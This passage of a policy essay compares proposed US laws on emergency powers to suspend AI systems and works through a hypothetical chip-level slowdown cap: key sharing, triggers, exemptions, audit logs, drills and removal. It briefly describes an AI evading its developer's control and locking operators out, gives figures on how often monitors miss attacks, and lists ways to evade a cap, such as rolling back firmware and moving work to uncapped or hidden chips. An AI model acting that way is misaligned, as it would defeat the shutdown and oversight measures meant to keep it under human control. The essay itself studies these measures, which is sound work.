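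The Secretary could order such suspensions only in response to a covered incident, and the response would have to be proportionate. But the bill defines loss of control broadly, and once companies have built a channel through which the department can identify accounts, officials will have a reason to use it for ordinary law enforcement. To stay on good terms with their regulator, companies might comply with an informal request, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-5.6. Deleting the reference to terms of service would barely weaken the bill, since companies can already enforce their own terms.

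### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill in July. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require leading developers to publish safety plans, and the largest to hire licensed outside evaluators. One section gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power that differs from Lieu's in almost every detail:

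| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What an order may stop | Mainly use of the system | Development, release or internal use |
| Required shutdown function | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Expiry of an order | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
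| Conditions for lifting an order | None stated | The order must state them |
| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The risk must also come from particular causes, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. An outside evaluator who found such an imminent risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary better authority. The Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, apply an order to a training run, and limit an order to particular users or uses, whereas Lutnick's June letter in effect cut off everyone. The Act's reporting duty covers any loss of control of a frontier model, with no exception for tests, so it would probably have applied to the July break-in. A person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

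The expiry rules are also stricter. The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new written finding based on current facts. The number of renewals is unlimited, but the Secretary would have to publish each one, possibly with redactions, and the developer could challenge it in court.

The weak point of the FRONTIER Act is judicial review. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A developer could ask Commerce for a hearing within 10 days, and Commerce would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order could run for up to 45 days without ordinary judicial review. The June licence requirement lasted 18 days, so an identical order under the Act could end before any such review.

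To stop officials from acting outside its procedure, the FRONTIER Act would make that procedure the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But officials might avoid this clause by giving a different reason, such as espionage, or by giving no reason, as Lutnick did. Lieu's bill has no such clause and would leave export controls available as an alternative.

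The two bills also treat their thresholds in opposite ways. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. This prevents officials from widening their own power by regulation, but if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with computing below the threshold, the power won't cover those models until Congress amends the act.

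The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to be able to carry out an order. They would need an incident response plan, but the bill does not list functions they must keep ready or require shutdown drills. The two bills could complement each other, since the AI Kill Switch Act mainly supplies the capability to carry out orders and the FRONTIER Act sets clearer limits on authority.

### Anthropic's draft

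In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This threshold resembles the FRONTIER Act's, and the bills differ mainly in who decides whether a model meets it.

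Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

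A court hearing is a reasonable safeguard after June's unexplained order. It can be quick. DigiCert's customer won its restraining order the day it sued, although the judge had heard only one side. Commerce would have to prove a technical forecast about a new model, probably against a company that knew far more about the model. If the judge wanted several weeks of expert evidence, the model could stay in use in the meantime.

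Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are today, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June position that the government needed more power to block dangerous models than existing law gave it. In its policy framework, Anthropic had also said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal regime. According to Hashim, the draft lets evaluators certify themselves and gives Commerce no power to set standards for them.

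Anthropic has an interest in the question because it is the only company the government has publicly forced to withdraw its models. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim is generally critical but thinks the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

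### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act mostly argue that it fills a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Companies already have strong reasons to keep this ability, but customers and competitors press them to keep systems running, and safety staff could cite a legal duty when resisting that pressure.

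Some opponents of the bill think the danger is imaginary. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue system that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it, and dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. Those who take the scenario more seriously can fault the bill for not requiring the shutdown function to be independent of the system it is supposed to stop. Without that independence, one set of stolen passwords could disable both the operators' ordinary and emergency controls.

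*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 specifies who would use it and much of what it would shut off. The objection about when it could be used is the strongest, because three of the bill's four kinds of incident have no minimum level of harm.

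The bill also relates to foreign governments' existing worry about losing access to American models. Its title will make American diplomats' job harder. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked them to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

### Congress in December 2026

In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill in the Senate, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it, according to Bolt (2026), *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. So the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. That week Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment"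 (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have also been working on a bipartisan bill, which Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report that the bill was put on hold over disagreements with Anthropic, including one about giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. A single company's objections may have delayed the bill, though this account is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources.

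The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted to pass it before the end of the year, and his influence grew when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. He was also preparing a separate bill on AI testing and disclosure, with federal standards that states could strengthen. Trahan had published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would also keep more protective state laws, but she had not released the new text by 26 November. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

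## How a slowdown feature could be tested, authorised and ended

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would give officials new powers over AI companies, but neither would add a slowdown feature to the chips themselves. Suppose a chip maker adds a cap on computation to the attestation software on its data-centre chips. Each chip must renew a signed licence every day. The licence normally allows full speed, but in an emergency the issuer grants half-speed licences instead. This feature is hypothetical, but researchers have published designs for most of its parts.

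### Telling the buyers

The quickest way to install the cap would be a firmware update to chips that customers already own. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting large training runs by restricting computing power. They think a firmware version of licensing could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. A version that is harder to tamper with would use a security device beside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a device of this kind that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing machines.

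The maker of a chip with a slowdown feature has to decide what to tell its customers about it. A secret feature might survive longer, because operators would not look for ways to disable it or buy other chips to avoid it. But many engineers would have to keep the secret, and foreign governments already look for such features. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on suspicion alone, the company published a denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

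Secrecy would also make the cap less usable. Nobody could rehearse it with the people who run the data centres. The first activation would reveal it, and an operator whose machines suddenly dropped to half speed would reasonably suspect a fault or an attack and try to undo it. The maker would therefore have installed, without its customers' consent, a control that might work once at best.

Disclosure also has a serious drawback. Some buyers would look for other suppliers. Others might keep the chips but stop running the attestation software, and so lose its ordinary benefits, such as proof that a rented machine is safe for confidential data. If the cap drove customers away from attestation, it would damage the provenance system that it depends on.

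Honest disclosure would have to cover who can activate the cap, how far it can slow a chip, for how long, and how any of this could later change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends open-source hardware that outsiders can examine, with functions that its controllers can update as needs change. A buyer could inspect such a chip thoroughly and still not know what it would do after an update. A contract could help by listing functions that updates may not add.

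### Sharing the keys

Whoever signs the licences controls the cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licences that need a signature from one particular government, any government in a group, a majority of the group, or all of them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, favours a quorum because a thief would then have to steal several keys. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping backup keys in several places, since chips would stop permanently if somebody destroyed every key.

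Sharing keys has an odd effect here because a signature is permission to run. Suppose there are five key holders, each with an independent 90% chance of responding on a given day.

| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that a day's renewal succeeds | Refusals that stop the chips | Stolen keys that defeat an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Over 99.99% | 5 | 1 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 3 | 3 |
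| All five | 59% | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures to renew a licence protects best against thieves, but it would let any one holder stop everyone's chips by not signing. Requiring three of five is a much better balance, and licences that lasted several days would keep the chips running through a missed renewal.

Separating routine licence renewals from emergency orders would also reduce the danger. A server could renew every licence at the current speed, and only a quorum could change the speed. The server's operator could still stop the chips by switching off the server.

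Licences can also single out one company, which a general rule cannot easily do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a rule built into every chip applies to everyone, so whoever sets it has little arbitrary power over any one operator. Under the scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), chips would accept new rules only if all the parties to an agreement, or a large fraction of them, had signed those rules. A general rule suits an industry-wide slowdown. Individual licences would be useful against a company that had broken the law, but they are easier to abuse.

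At least one of the signatures required for a domestic cap should come from outside the executive branch, perhaps from a court. The order that took Anthropic's models offline needed only one official's signature.

### Choosing a trigger

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a trigger based on the amount of computation in a training run, because officials can measure it before the model exists. They suggest that a panel of experts keep the threshold current by lowering it when a new model matches an older one on a broad set of tests with less computation.

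Researchers disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Four of them set limits on training computation, which vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Any training limit would also miss capabilities that a developer adds afterwards. Ansari (2026) says in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one system may take only 10^24 in another that does more computing each time it answers.

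An automatic trigger would stop officials from favouring friends or delaying for political reasons. OpenAI adopted something close to one for its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That default makes sense when a company is pausing its own agents, because the company would bear the consequences of a mistake.

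Other people would bear the consequences of a national trigger's mistakes. If a monitor checked 20 data centres every hour and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Real monitors also miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials for each. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Making it more sensitive would probably catch more attacks but cause more false alarms.

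IFP proposes a less automatic approach, in which crossing a threshold would require officials to consider moving resources away from the dangerous research. A mixture of the two approaches is probably best. An alarm could automatically pause one data centre for half an hour, while a slowdown lasting weeks would need a quorum and published reasons. This would give people time to catch a false alarm before it led to a long, expensive slowdown.

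### How far to slow, and what to exempt

Half speed is much less severe than the 1% fallback in RAND's licensing scheme, and most services could continue in some form. But a general cap might not slow the work that worries officials. A developer that normally used half its chips for training and half to serve customers could switch all of them to training and, even at half speed, train its new model as fast as before.

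IFP's version of pacing aims instead to move resources from the riskiest automated research to customers, new applications and safety work. A cap could encourage this shift only if it treated these kinds of work differently.

The obvious first step, exempting inference (the running of finished models), would protect customers but leave a large gap, because AI systems that design experiments and write research code are also running inference. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California therefore treat the power to restrict inference as separate from the power to restrict training. They also hope to leave personal computers alone, unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little computing power.

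Safety research is another candidate for an exemption. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests allowing further training that makes a model safer, provided it doesn't add much capability. Attestation cannot determine whether training meets these conditions, so somebody would have to judge, and the essay relies on human inspectors inside the companies.

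Hospitals and other essential services would need exemptions before any slowdown order, since DigiCert found that it could not separate urgent cases from disorganised ones in a day. Any exemption could also be misused to keep other work running. One safeguard would be to exempt only a fixed amount of computing, such as a hospital's average use over the previous three months, so that the hospital could not quietly rent spare capacity to an AI developer.

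### Keeping a log

Al Ramiah and colleagues adopt a system of digital "receipts" to catch developers who split one large training run into many small ones. Each chip attaches a count of the operations it performed to its results, and the next chip adds its own count. An auditor can then add up the computation behind a finished model. The most tamper-resistant version needs security hardware that does not exist yet.

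Everyone must also trust the hardware that writes the receipts. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid this by monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device would hash all the traffic in and out, and optical splitters would let the operator check what the auditor receives. The auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a separate, secure facility check it.

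Auditors could check a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give auditors a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. Their device covers only traffic entering or leaving the cluster, so it detects hidden work mainly when somebody tries to take the results out.

For each use of the cap, the log should also record who signed the order, which chips received it, and how fast they ran before and after. The chips' owners should be able to read the log, because Vodafone Greece had interception software in its exchanges but no proper log of who was using it.

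### An illustrative drill

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 identical, fully busy chips, operators receive an order to halve computation. The cap is installed on 80% of the chips, 95% of those give valid attestations, and the operators of 90% of the chips with valid attestations comply. Some operators who do not comply might, for instance, go back to firmware without the cap.

| Group | Chips | Work after the order, in full-speed chips |
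|---|---|---|
| No cap installed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Cap installed, but no valid attestation | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Valid attestation, operator does not comply | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Slowed to half speed | 68,400 | 34,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 65,800 |

A cap intended to cut computing by 50% would cut it by only about 34%, because some chips lack the cap and some companies would not comply. To reach 50%, the government would have to slow the chips that are effectively capped to about 27% of their normal speed, so compliant companies would face a deeper slowdown to make up for the others. Installing the cap on every chip would raise the cut to 43%, whereas perfect compliance would raise it only to 38%.

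The result also depends on how many chips the refusing operators run. If one company ran 40% of the chips with valid attestations and defied the order while everyone else obeyed, the cut would be only 23%. A survey that counted operators instead of chips could easily miss this.

The cap could slow every chip without a valid attestation, including these 4,000, which would raise the total cut to 36%. But such chips would then run slowly even when there was no emergency, and many of their owners might only have installed a faulty update.

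A real drill would probably be much smaller, perhaps 2,000 chips whose owners volunteered them for an hour on a Sunday. It could show whether the chips accept the order, slow to the right speed, recover afterwards and keep an accurate log. It could also reveal faults such as an out-of-date telephone number or an exempt hospital whose chips slowed anyway. The drill should cover whole clusters, so that a few slowed chips do not stall a larger training job.

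The drill's results would probably be too favourable. In the illustrative figures, chips with the cap installed show a cut of 43%, but a tester who checked only those chips would miss the 20,000 without it. Volunteers are also likely to comply. Choosing chips at random would be better. If 1% of chips falsely reported that they had slowed down, independent checks on 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the tester has a complete list of chips.

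Most customers would wait out an hour-long Sunday drill, so it could not show what a company would do if obeying meant losing months of work. It also could not show whether the licence server could handle the whole fleet at once or how a court would rule.

IFP's proposed contest would test motives better than a drill, whose volunteers have no reason to cheat. Each team would get a small computing cluster, sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it, and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or proving that a rival had broken them. But each cluster might draw less than a megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100-class chips, so the contest would provide little evidence about a fleet of 100,000.

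Real activations would teach officials more than drills, and frequent use would keep the cap in working order, but officials might also find new uses for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues already list reasons for refusing to renew a chip's licence: the chip has moved to a prohibited country, it has links to a banned user, or new export controls apply to it. These may be good reasons, but if officials acted on them every week, the emergency control would become an ordinary tool of trade policy. Testing the cap often but activating it rarely would keep most of the benefit. The maker could enforce the distinction between tests and activations with a separate test key that slowed a chip for no more than an hour before its ordinary licence took over again.

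### Where the work would go

The drill assumes that all work stays where it was, but customers would offer more money to the owners of the 31,600 chips still running at full speed. A training run that needed 30,000 chips could continue without slowing if its developer managed to rent nearly all of these uncapped chips in places with fast enough connections. The national figures would still show a large cut. If the uncapped chips had been idle a quarter of the time before the order, and displaced work then filled that idle time, total work would fall by about 29%.

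Finding uncapped chips abroad would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-class chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

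Small sites used to matter less because training needed very fast connections between chips. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but the method makes it harder to assume that scattered chips are harmless.

Companies could also do more training before the order arrived. Suppose a developer normally used half its chips for training and learned a month ahead that its chips would be capped at half speed for three months. If it used all its chips for training during that month, it would do an extra month's worth. If it then returned to its usual split, it would lose a month and a half of training during the cap, so the extra training beforehand would make up two-thirds of the loss.

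Keeping the triggers secret would stop companies from rushing to finish work before an order, but trading halts were acceptable because their triggers were published. A better answer is to count work done in the weeks before an order against each company's allowance, which would leave little reason to rush. However, officials would then need continuous figures on every company's computing, even in years with no emergency.

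### Ending the order and removing the cap

When an emergency order lapses, companies get their freedom back without anyone having to act, but a chip that needs a licence to run stops unless somebody renews the licence. If an official did nothing on the order's last day, the chips could therefore stay slow or stop altogether, even though the law no longer allowed the restriction.

In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance counts operations instead of days, so the chip could not detect that a slowdown order's end date had passed. A law could give a court a separate key to restore full-speed licences as soon as the order ended. Extending the order should require a new quorum and current evidence, while ending it should require neither.

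Any extension would also have to account for new chips. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, growth would offset a 34% cut in about six months, returning total computing to its level before the order, even if new chips were as likely to be slowed as the old ones. Lifting the cap in one step would raise total computing by about half. Officials could avoid that jump by raising the speed gradually, with time to check for trouble at each stage.

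A slowdown order should say from the start what has to change before officials can begin lifting the slowdown. If a faulty safety test caused it, for example, the condition might be that an outside evaluator has repeated the test successfully. A condition such as "when AI is safe" would let officials continue the slowdown indefinitely.

Removing the cap would be fairly easy if it existed only in firmware. The maker could issue a version without it, and owners could use attestation to show that a chip was running that version. But a cap built into the circuits might outlast the law that authorised it. Petrie's chips start with an allowance of zero every time they are switched on, and the keys they trust are wired in permanently. After a repeal, somebody would have to keep issuing licences for years, or publish the signing key so that owners could issue their own. If the chip maker went bankrupt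 without doing either, working machines would become useless. A plan for retiring the cap should therefore exist before the first chip is sold.

### Keeping provenance and slowdown apart

Many of these problems would be smaller if provenance tools had no slowdown feature. Buyers could still prove where their chips were and what the chips were running, without giving anyone a way to slow them. An attacker who stole a provenance key could make false claims about a chip but couldn't use the key to stop a fleet of chips.

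Supporters of the Chip Security Act rely on this separation. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that location software would place a chip to within about 50 miles, remain under the chip owner's control and not affect the chip's performance. The group rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip partly because the software could not read anyone's data. It also thinks buyers would gain, because the United States could export more chips to countries it now worries about.

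The law might not keep the two functions apart, though. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the bill would also have officials consider mechanisms that degrade a chip's performance or shut it off. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed wording in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* under which nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. This is weaker than a prohibition, although the CAIS Action Fund describes similar wording as one. The amendment also requires the Secretary to study ways of preventing unauthorised use and allows "enhanced" mechanisms later. An outright ban would reassure buyers more.

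Governments have other ways to slow a known company. Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions at the data-centre level as technically ready, and restrictions through special chip hardware as low in readiness. A proposal in AI Frontiers would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading companies, with access to buildings, work logs and computing records. The inspectors could also check that the companies' kill switches worked. This would be very intrusive and would require both governments to agree, but it would not need new chips. IFP accepts that enforcement within the United States may not need new technology either, because the government can threaten legal action.

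The strongest argument for building a slowdown feature in advance is that a crisis would leave no time to build a better one. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments must develop the tools before they need them, and new hardware is estimated to take years. IFP says that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to verify how others use AI computing. A cap built during an emergency would probably be insecure and untested, and officials might be tempted to install it secretly.

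This is a good argument for starting early, but a weaker one for putting the cap into every commercial chip. IFP recommends shared hardware for testing verification devices, followed by a complete data centre built around them. Engineers could also develop a slowdown feature there and test it against attacks, without adding it to ordinary provenance tools. If Congress later authorised the cap, companies could install it openly at the largest American data centres, where a few known operators control many of the chips.

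That approach would leave older chips and chips abroad uncapped, and that gap might be too large for a treaty with a hostile government. A built-in cap would eventually cover more of those chips. But foreign buyers have the most reason to fear an American switch, and they would have years to find other chips before anyone used it.
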